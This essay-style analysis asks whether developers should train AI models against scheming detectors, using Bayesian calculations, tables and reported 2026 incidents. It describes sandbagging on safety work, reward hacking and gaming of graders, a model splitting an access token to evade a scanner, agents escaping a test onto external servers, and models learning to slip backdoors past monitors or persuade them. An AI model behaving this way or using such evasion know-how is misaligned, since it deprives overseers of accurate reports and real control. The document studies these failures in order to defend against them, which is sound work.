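$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

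The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. The second is the prior odds, the odds that a model from this training method is aligned before anyone tests it. Both depend on how the developer trains the model.

In MacDermott's example, prior odds of alignment of 1:9 and a likelihood ratio of 9 give a passing model a 50% chance of being aligned. If a developer instead used the detector in training and every model passed, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. If this training also raised the prior odds to 2:1, a passing model would have a 67% chance of being aligned, even though passing the test would no longer be evidence of alignment.

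In MacDermott's pessimistic case, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the prior odds stay at 1:9. To beat resampling in his example, training on the detector would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%, which would be a large effect for a penalty. The threshold is lower for a weak detector. With a likelihood ratio of 2, resampling gives odds of only 2:9, so training would do better if it raised the aligned share above 18%. Developers lose less by training on a weak detector, although this training is also less likely to improve the model.

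Training can also push the likelihood ratio below 1, so that passing becomes evidence of misalignment. The reply describes a test that rewards models for confessing very few mistakes. A mostly aligned model has some faults and admits them, while a misaligned model can pass by denying everything. If misaligned models were twice as likely to pass, prior odds of 1:9 in favor of alignment would fall to 1:18. The developer would do better to use the first model trained than to wait for one that passed. Training on such a test could also lower the prior odds.

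The reply's main argument that a detector might raise the prior odds is a version of the argument for catching deception early. The developer could use the detector to guide the model's early values while the detector still works, and accept that it will be useless later. This would help only if those values survive a great deal of further training.

Whether the penalty is the better choice also depends on how many training runs a company can afford. In the reply's example, each run costs \$10 billion, so MacDermott's average of 5.6 runs would cost about \$56 billion. A company with money for three runs would have only a 45% chance of getting a model that passes the test. If all three models failed and it released the third anyway, that model would have about a 1% chance of being aligned. The company would therefore end up with an aligned model about 23% of the time. The penalty would be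 better if it raised the aligned share above 23%, which is less than half the share it needs when the company can keep training models until one passes.

If a company can afford only one run and will release the model whatever the test shows, only the prior odds matter. The reply suggests that companies with more money use cheap trial runs to find and drop bad ideas, because this works better than drawing again at random. This approach would also make the search less random, which increases the pressure that *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes.

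### Weak and strong schemers

MacDermott's example treats all misaligned models as equally bad. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* separates weak schemers from strong ones, which the detector doesn't catch. Without the detector, training would produce a share $A$ of aligned models, $W$ of weak schemers and $S$ of strong schemers, so $A + W + S = 1$.

The essay assumes that training against the detector removes all the weak schemers. The remaining question is how the other two shares change. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. If $A'$ and $S'$ are the shares after training, then

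$$\frac{A'}{S'} = R\,\frac{A}{S}, \qquad A' + S' = 1$$

Solving for the new share of strong schemers gives

$$S' = \frac{S}{S + R A}$$

This share does not rise if $S + RA \geq 1$. Because $S = 1 - A - W$, the condition becomes $RA \geq A + W$, or

$$R \geq 1 + \frac{W}{A}$$

With $A = 0.6$, $W = 0.3$ and $S = 0.1$, the threshold is $1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5$. If training only removes the weak schemers, $R = 1$ and the share of strong schemers rises from 10% to $0.1/0.7$, or about 14%. The 30% that used to be weak schemers is split 6:1 between aligned models and strong schemers.

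| $R$ | Aligned | Strong schemers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

In every row, training increases the share of aligned models. Even at $R = 0.5$, where training favours strong schemers over aligned models, the aligned share rises from 60% to 75%. The essay nevertheless counts the first two rows as failures, because its main concern is schemers that developers cannot detect. To succeed by that standard, training has to favour aligned models strongly enough that their share grows by at least as much as the weak schemers' share falls, which an $R$ above 1 does not guarantee.

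The more weak schemers there are, the more space there is to fill. If strong schemers stay at 10%, the threshold rises as follows:

| Weak schemers | Aligned | Threshold for $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 80% | 10% | 9 |

The third row is the essay's own example. A company runs a detector of scheming thoughts on several versions of a model, such as rejected release candidates, and concludes that about 60% are weak schemers. It assumes that fewer than 10% are strong schemers at their level of ability, which leaves at least 30% aligned. The company should therefore train against the detector only if it expects $R$ to be at least 3. The essay finds little evidence that training generalises that well, and recommends not training against the detector.

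According to the essay, more alarms should make a developer more cautious. They provide more examples of bad behaviour, which teach the model better what to avoid but also specify more precisely which failures the detector can catch.

$W$ is a share of models, not of responses, so the number of models that set off alarms matters. A thousand alarms from one model may be useful and varied training data, but they provide little evidence of how often training produces schemers. Alarms from eight out of ten separately trained models suggest that the training method usually produces schemers, and that some of them would become strong schemers under a penalty. If some of those alarms are false and the models are actually aligned, the estimate of $W$ is too high and the estimate of $A$ is too low, so the calculated threshold is too high.

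The essay argues that when $R$ exceeds the threshold, being able to use the detector to stop weak schemers when they misbehave is no reason to avoid training on it. The detector only stops weak schemers, and training would remove those anyway while also reducing the number of strong ones. Below the threshold, the developer has to choose between more aligned models and fewer undetectable schemers.

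### Why $R$ is hard to estimate

To calculate $R$, a developer has to know how many strong schemers there are before and after training, but the detector cannot find them. The essay suggests building several detectors with uncorrelated errors, training against some and testing with the others. It adds that the result might not hold in situations that nobody measured.

The held-out detectors may also get worse during training, which can reverse the conclusion. With the earlier shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, imagine that a held-out detector catches half of the strong schemers before training and has no false alarms. After training against the other detector, it flags 2% of models. If it still catches half of the strong schemers, they make up 4% of models, and $R$ is 4. If it now catches only a tenth of them, they make up 20% of models, and $R$ is about 0.67. The developer sees 2% in both cases,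 so can't tell from this figure whether $R$ is above or below the threshold of 1.5.

A commenter on the essay doubts that anyone can currently find enough uncorrelated detectors to make such an estimate. He also worries that companies have an incentive to announce success, and that proving them wrong is much harder once they have disabled the most obvious detector. Another commenter notes that researchers cannot collect strong schemers to practise on, because any schemer they can recognise is by definition a weak one. In practice the line between weak and strong is unclear and depends on effort and luck, so researchers would have to work with borderline cases and try to learn to recognise stronger schemers.

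Experiments show that $R$ varies even for one type of detector. Using GRPO with the same kind of probe, Cundy and Gleave trained models that were mostly honest or mostly lying, depending on the probe's threshold. They warn that their method never removes the incentive to lie, so even the settings that produced honest models may stop doing so if a model explores more.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the result depended on whether the researchers updated the probes during training. They used probes as the only alignment signal, passing gradients through them and adding a KL term to limit other changes. One of their models was a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. When they trained it against fixed probes, its activations soon moved to the side the probes accepted, but it kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probes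 after every training step made harmful answers much less common, while scores on general tests stayed close to their earlier level.

The models rarely learned to refuse. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model explained that a "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated deception probes, and it became more honest on the MASK benchmark. In both cases, new linear probes could still detect the unwanted property after training. Updating the probes therefore made them more effective, as Nanda expected, without the loss of readability he feared.

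These results resemble what we would expect from a low $R$ with fixed probes and a high $R$ with updated ones, but they don't measure $R$, which describes how training changes the mix of models that many training runs would produce. The experiment shows only how training changed the behaviour of a few models. The Llama model also complied with harmful requests openly, so its starting behaviour was easy to detect.

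Measuring that mix would take many runs. In Zhou and Tao's coding experiment, three of the six runs with early-decision monitors ended with few hacks and three with many. If all six had used the same method, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of good runs would be about 12% to 88%, which means the ratio of good runs to bad ones could be anywhere from 0.13 to 7.5. A company that trains one frontier model at a time will have even less data.

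The essay concedes that the framework replaces one vague judgement, whether to train, with another, how well the training will generalise. This is still some progress, because the formula specifies how well the training must generalise. A developer who finds that 80% of models are weak schemers can reject the penalty without estimating $R$ precisely, as long as nothing suggests that $R$ is anywhere near 9.

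### The two models with the same numbers

MacDermott's example and the three-type model seem to support different policies. The new calculations below compare them by using the same numbers in both. Neither MacDermott nor the essay makes this comparison.

In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned. The test catches 90% of the misaligned ones, so 81% of all models are weak schemers and 9% are strong schemers. The threshold is

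$$R \geq 1 + \frac{0.81}{0.10} = 9.1$$

In his pessimistic outcome for the penalty, 10% of models are aligned and 90% are misaligned but pass the detector. The ratio of aligned models to strong schemers falls from 10:9 to 1:9, so $R = 0.1$.

Resampling corresponds to $R = 1$. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* pointed out that if training attempts are independent, restarting after every alarm only removes weak schemers.

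| Policy | Aligned | Weak schemers | Strong schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Resample until one passes ($R = 1$) | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Penalty, pessimistic case ($R = 0.1$) | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Penalty at the threshold ($R = 9.1$) | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Resampling produces an aligned model 53% of the time in the three-type model, compared with 50% in MacDermott's calculation. His figure is lower because his test rejects 10% of aligned models, and the three-type model has no such false alarms.

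Resampling cuts the total share of misaligned models from 90% to 47%, but raises the share of strong schemers from 9% to 47%. MacDermott would count this as a large improvement, but it fails the threshold rule. Resampling would fail that rule for any numbers that include some weak schemers, because its $R$ is always 1. Selecting with a detector is still better than training on it in this example, because the pessimistic penalty produces nearly twice as many strong schemers, but selection doesn't avoid the problem that the threshold describes.

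Much of the increase comes from retrying until a model passes. A company that trains one model and gives up if it fails has a 9% chance of releasing a strong schemer, a 10% chance of releasing an aligned model, and an 81% chance of releasing nothing. The chance of releasing a strong schemer rises to 22% with up to three attempts and 47% with no limit. If the runs are independent, more attempts make the company more likely to release a model but don't change how trustworthy a passing model is.

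Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a weak schemer is compared with a strong one. Let $c$ be the harm from a weak schemer as a fraction of the harm from a strong schemer, and count aligned models as harmless. Keeping the first model then has an expected harm of $S + cW$, and resampling has an expected harm of $S'$. Resampling does less harm when

$$c > \frac{S' - S}{W} = \frac{S}{A + S}$$

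The right-hand side equals $S'$, the share of strong schemers among models that pass. This makes sense because resampling replaces a known weak schemer with a model that has an $S'$ chance of being a strong one.

With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, resampling is the better choice if a weak schemer is at least 14% as harmful as a strong one. With MacDermott's numbers, it has to be at least 47% as harmful. If the company can watch the model closely and limit what it does, a weak schemer may do little damage, and keeping it could be safer. The essay makes an exception for developers who must soon hand everything over to AI, because a weak schemer could then cause a catastrophe too. In that case $c$ is close to 1 and resampling is clearly better.

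For the pessimistic penalty, the same comparison gives $(0.90 - 0.09)/0.81 = 1$. This penalty turns every weak schemer into a strong one and creates no aligned models, so it could reduce harm only if the schemers that developers can catch were more dangerous than the ones they can't.

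## Which detectors to train on and what to do after an alarm

MacDermott's hypothetical company has one detector and must choose between training on it and testing with it. Real developers have several. For example, they could train a coding model against a judge that reads its final reports, and keep an activation probe and a chain-of-thought monitor out of the reward. Any misconduct that survives this training will mostly be the kinds the judge misses, so the held-out detectors are useful only if they catch those kinds.

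### Why correlated misses matter

Suppose again that two detectors each miss 10% of a model's bad acts. If their misses are independent, 1% of the acts escape both. If they miss exactly the same acts, 10% do. For cases in between,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share that each detector misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Dividing by $p$ gives $p + \rho(1-p)$, the chance that the held-out detector misses an act that the training detector has already missed. If training removes every act that the training detector flags and changes nothing else, only the acts it missed remain.

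| Correlation | Acts that escape both | Share of remaining acts that the held-out detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the held-out detector catches 90% of bad acts in every row, so developers can't use that figure to predict how useful the detector will be after training. To predict that, they need to know which acts it misses.

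Records of real misconduct are a poor guide to how correlated the detectors' misses are, because an act that every detector misses never enters the records. Suppose two detectors each flag 900 of 1,000 bad acts, and 50 acts escape both. The developers know of 950 acts, 850 of which both detectors flagged. If they assume that the misses are independent, the standard estimate of the total is $900 \times 900 / 850$, or about 953, so they would conclude that about three acts had escaped them instead of 50. To measure the correlation, researchers need misconduct that they planted themselves or can identify without the detectors.

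One reader of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed an experiment along these lines. Researchers would test several misalignment detectors on the same benchmark and train a model against one of them. They would then measure how much less the model misbehaved and how much worse the other detectors had become at catching the remaining misbehaviour. Repeating this with each detector would show which ones fail together. The experiment would also need control runs without a detector penalty, because Taufeeque and colleagues' probes stopped working even on models that had never been trained against them.

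Some evidence favours training on more than one detector. In an Anthropic experiment that the essay describes, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the final code, the model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors. When a second monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to persuade that monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When trained against both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to get more backdoors through without setting off the reasoning monitor. The monitors apparently had different weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one failed on the other.

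The essay argues for training on many different detectors for this reason, and suggests that good behaviour may then be the easiest thing to learn. A commenter replied that developers need a held-out detector to find out whether that has happened, and that giving one up altogether would be a sign of desperation. The author answered that parents rarely avoid teaching a child something just so they can test the child on it later. But parents also watch their children for years in situations they didn't arrange, which is a kind of held-out test, and developers get much less of that before they release a model.

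Another researcher would divide the detectors into three groups: one to train on, one for choosing between training methods, and one, made up of the best detectors, for raising an alarm if alignment was failing. Developers would put almost no detectors in the training group unless they had a great many with different weaknesses.

### How much pressure each response puts on the detector

Penalising an alarm is only one way to act on it. The more closely training follows the detector's output, the more the model can learn about what the detector misses. From most pressure to least, the main responses are:

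| Response | What the detector's output determines |
|---|---|
| A penalty in the loss or reward | How training changes the weights at every step |
| Choosing between training methods by score | Which methods the developers keep |
| Diagnosing the cause and changing the training | Where the developers look for a fault |
| Rolling back | Which saved version training restarts from |
| Halting | Whether training continues |

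For example, using a detector to choose the best of 32 training methods passes at most five bits of information from the detector to the final model, far less than using it as a training penalty can.

When developers use an alarm for diagnosis, it might lead them to a batch of coding tasks with broken tests. They then repair whatever is wrong with the tests, so the detector has little influence on the result. Some selection pressure remains, because they will probably stop looking once the alarms stop. If they try one repair after another until the alarms stop, without understanding why the last one worked, they are choosing between methods by their detector scores.

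Rolling back works best after developers have diagnosed the problem. Suppose a probe's readings for reward hacking start to rise partway through a training run. The developers stop the run, fix the tasks responsible, and resume from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) made before the rise. The new run could still produce a model that cheats in ways the probe misses, but training would not have rewarded it for avoiding the probe. The second attempt's chance of success depends partly on how far back the developers go and how much they learned from the first.

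OpenAI has used the last response. In July 2026, agents running on one of its internal research models escaped from a cybersecurity test and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause also followed early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one large run restarted on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

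A halt gives developers time but doesn't change the model. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI still had to find the cause of the model's faults because it planned to reuse the base model.

### Repairing the tasks

An example shows why the choice of remedy matters. Suppose a coding model makes 100 attempts at tasks with flawed tests. It works honestly in 60, and 40% of those pass. It cheats blatantly in 30 and subtly in 10, and cheating always passes. A detector catches every blatant cheat and none of the subtle ones. A pass earns 1 point, and reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that earn more than the average and weakens those that earn less. The table shows how far each behaviour's reward is above or below the average at the start.

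| Response | Honest work | Blatant cheating | Subtle cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.24 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Discard flagged attempts | −0.09 | Not used | +0.51 |
| Give flagged attempts no reward | +0.06 | −0.34 | +0.66 |
| Repair the tests so that cheating fails | +0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Only the repair weakens subtle cheating, because it works whether or not the detector caught the cheat. Penalising flagged attempts gives subtle cheating its largest advantage. Discarding them gives it a smaller advantage but leaves honest work slightly below average, whereas penalising them puts honest work slightly above.

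*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated and gamed benchmarks. On alignment tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. It had learned from the flawed, unrepaired tasks a way of behaving that carried over to anything resembling a graded task.

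OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 start with this kind of repair. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends using AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, and adjusting graders to penalise exploits. Those graders should not see the model's reasoning, which leaves it available as a held-out detector.

A fault may also come from something the model does badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During one task, a security scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new evaluations from such incidents. It found that its models became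 worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer.

The company also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When it replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much the memory training contributed. The model had also openly explained, in its comments and reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A model that hid its reasons would be much harder to diagnose.

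### Discarding flagged samples

Developers can't always repair a task, because they may not know what is wrong with it. They can still flag bad responses with an external classifier, or by asking the model afterwards whether it misbehaved, and leave those responses out of training. Both methods will probably miss subtler cheating as models improve.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers let a model learn to hack its rewards, filtered the hacks out of its responses, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still hacked and was still misaligned, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. A possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output that shows no sign of them. If that is right, no filter that looks for individual hacks could have solved the problem. Fel and colleagues found that removing 30,000 suspicious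 pairs of answers barely helped with sycophancy, which also suggests that a model can learn a fault from data that looks clean.

The result doesn't rule out filtering in general. The Anthropic researchers did not test discarding flagged responses while the first model was still learning, which might have kept it from learning to cheat habitually. Filtering may also work better on data from a model that rarely cheats. That is closer to what Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, when it used filters to select examples from earlier models.

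### Teaching a principle

Developers can also treat the alarm as an example of a broader fault. Suppose a judge detects that a coding model left a failed test out of its report. The judge can describe this narrowly, as an omitted test result, or broadly, as letting the user believe that unfinished work is finished. Developers can turn the broad description into a principle and teach it to the model through constitutional AI or deliberative alignment. Unlike a penalty, which applies only to omissions the judge detects, the principle also covers those it misses.

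In a related method, the model sees the verdict on its finished attempt, then explains what the user really wanted and which tricks might have fooled the checker. A copy of the model reads this reflection and writes a better response. Training then teaches the original model to write such responses without seeing the reflection.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can spread in this way. OpenAI found that reinforcing beneficial traits in one area, such as health, could improve alignment in others. Models it trained on rules against scheming also behaved better in unfamiliar evaluations, though perhaps partly because they noticed the tests.

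Teaching principles may still damage the chain of thought. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that their reasoning lacked the final model's extreme repetition of odd words. The commenter doesn't think this proves that learning to imitate safe reasoning caused the change. But OpenAI used the method without good measurements of how it affected monitorability, and the commenter expects the same with other techniques that make products safer.

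### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting does not need a detector. Developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to pass the tests by any means. The model can then treat cheating as something it does on request. Developers leave the request out when they deploy the model.

The loss shows why this might work for a model that learns by imitating examples. If the model would cheat 5% of the time on an ordinary prompt, an example of cheating has a loss of $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, and training strongly pushes the model toward cheating. If the request already makes it cheat 80% of the time, the loss is only about 0.22, and training changes little.

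Developers don't need to know which examples contain misconduct, so there is no detector for the model to learn to evade. However, the method involves asking the model to misbehave during training. If the model behaves well anyway, training also rewards it for ignoring an instruction. Hacker Opus is some evidence that a model can confine bad behaviour to a particular context, as the method requires. It also shows a risk, because the behaviour came back whenever researchers recreated the context.

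### Sloppy work, sandbagging and scheming

Developers also have to decide which faults to train on. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training against sloppy work and reward hacking, and is much more cautious about scheming. It argues that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. If they are unsure whether a model is scheming, training is a more realistic option than shutting it down.

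One argument for this distinction is that developers can check for common faults without the detector. If a model oversells its work in one response out of 20, a random sample of 1,000 responses will contain about 50 cases, and people can check such samples by hand before and after training. If it schemes in one response out of a million, the sample will almost certainly contain no cases, so developers will depend on the detector.

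Even a company that insists on deploying a known schemer can use the alarm for something other than a penalty. *Catching AIs red-handed*, which the essay quotes, recommends varying the situation where the model misbehaved to produce more examples, training monitors on those examples, and searching old logs for earlier attempts. These steps improve the detectors. The company can also test whether a newly trained model would go along with a scheme its predecessor attempted.

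A commenter on the essay objects that training on everyday faults can make a detector less able to catch scheming. Suppose developers penalise a coding model for writing "nobody will check this" in its chain of thought. The model may become more careful, or it may just stop writing about what people will check, in which case the detector could miss a schemer that has the same thought. The commenter would keep the chain of thought as a held-out detector for almost everything and use only alignment methods that don't involve it. In this example, the developers could avoid the problem by penalising sloppy work in the finished code instead.

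*Why “training against scheming” is hard* (2025) defends the opposite view, that developers should train models not to scheme. Its author, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, argues that scheming arises when a capable system's goals conflict with the limits people set, and that work on hard tasks constantly produces such conflicts. A model that learns early not to scheme should explore scheming less during later training. The essay lists four ways this could fail:

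- **Narrow training:** the model schemes less in situations like those it trained on, but not in others.
- **Later pressure:** further training for success at tasks wears the lesson away.
- **A flawed reward model:** the model learns kinds of deception that the reward model doesn't recognise.
- **Deceptive alignment:** the model already has hidden aims, recognises the training and behaves well only while it lasts.

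The essay compares the second failure to a trader who attends one workshop on obeying the law and then works for years on bonuses that depend only on profit. It recommends continuing to train against scheming at every later stage that could encourage it, and combining several reward models. Although the essay argues for training on scheming, it still relies on held-out tests. Developers would use one set of very different tests only once, at the end. They would leave a further set unused until the model shows no scheming on the other tests and withstands determined attempts to provoke it.

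Hobbhahn would prioritize detecting scheming over preventing it if developers lack the resources to do both. He judged that, for models up to about the level of OpenAI's o3, a model with a 20% chance of being a hidden schemer and an 80% chance of not scheming is probably worse than a model that everyone knows is a schemer. If only harm matters, this implies that a known schemer does less than a fifth as much harm as a hidden one. He also values what researchers can learn from studying a caught schemer, so he could hold this view even if the difference in harm were smaller.

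Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is hard to place in this dispute. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model sometimes added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag the behavior. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when they described a task as capabilities work, and about 10% when they described it as safety research.

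Marcus Williams, who commented on the findings, said there was no evidence that the model did this strategically. It may have found the tasks suspicious and been reluctant to refuse openly. He added that misalignment might become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. In this case, comparing the model's behaviour under the two descriptions revealed a problem that the monitors had missed. Developers could train the model to perform equally well under both, but they would then need another test of whether it still held back on safety work that looked different.

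### What OpenAI does with its alarms

OpenAI published a description of its monitoring system on 29 October 2026. According to Diario TI, when a training sample sets off the monitors, the company keeps the sample in training with its reward unchanged to avoid teaching the model to hide misconduct.

This protects the monitors, but if a flagged response cheated successfully, training still reinforces the cheating. OpenAI therefore relies on repairing tasks and on graders that judge the model's actions to correct the problem. The monitors also still have some influence on training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that the company tracks alarms during reinforcement learning, and that they inform investigations and decisions about whether to continue or modify the training. This puts some pressure on the detector, though much less than a penalty would.

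Most monitored activity first goes through activation probes, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. The company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to a model-based reviewer to estimate how much they miss. If the reviewer found three real cases in that sample, the estimate would be about 60 in all the unflagged activity, plus any the reviewer missed. Activity from the largest training runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports.

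A held-out detector can catch misbehavior only in the activity it monitors. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover. METR and Redwood Research found other gaps when they tested the monitoring system as it stood in July 2026, before OpenAI expanded it. About 10% of the activity that should have been monitored in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could delay review by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws.

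Someone must also respond to an alarm in time. Help Net Security reported that in August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In late October, it was still working on a safeguard to make this pause automatic. False alarms were so common that only alerts from frontier training could wake someone at night. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

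### When a detector goes quiet

Developers benefit when a detector stops raising alarms, whether or not the model has improved. They have fewer alerts to investigate, can release the model sooner and have better results to publish. Stricter safety rules can strengthen this incentive, because a detector that raises few alarms helps a team meet them. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slows its releases.

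Companies already cite falling numbers of alarms as evidence of better alignment. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If false alarms are rare, the number of flags depends on two rates:

$$\text{flags} \approx \text{tasks} \times \text{misconduct rate} \times \text{true positive rate}$$

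The number of flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often, or if the monitor caught half as much of its misbehaviour. The second is a real possibility, because eWeek reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. But Astra also did better than Sol in separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised tasks, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. If OpenAI kept the monitors' alarms out of the reward while training Astra, as it says it now does, that is a further reason to think so.

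Developers who train against a detector need stronger evidence that their model is safe. Under the proposal to run safety evaluations on the version from before the penalties, and to trust the later version no more than that one, they would lose much of the benefit of silencing an alarm. Keeping the earlier version would also be useful, because researchers who later built a better detector could run it on both. If it flagged both versions equally often, the penalties had probably hidden the fault without removing it. Storing the weights costs very little compared with training the model, but the company would have to guard a system that it knows misbehaves.
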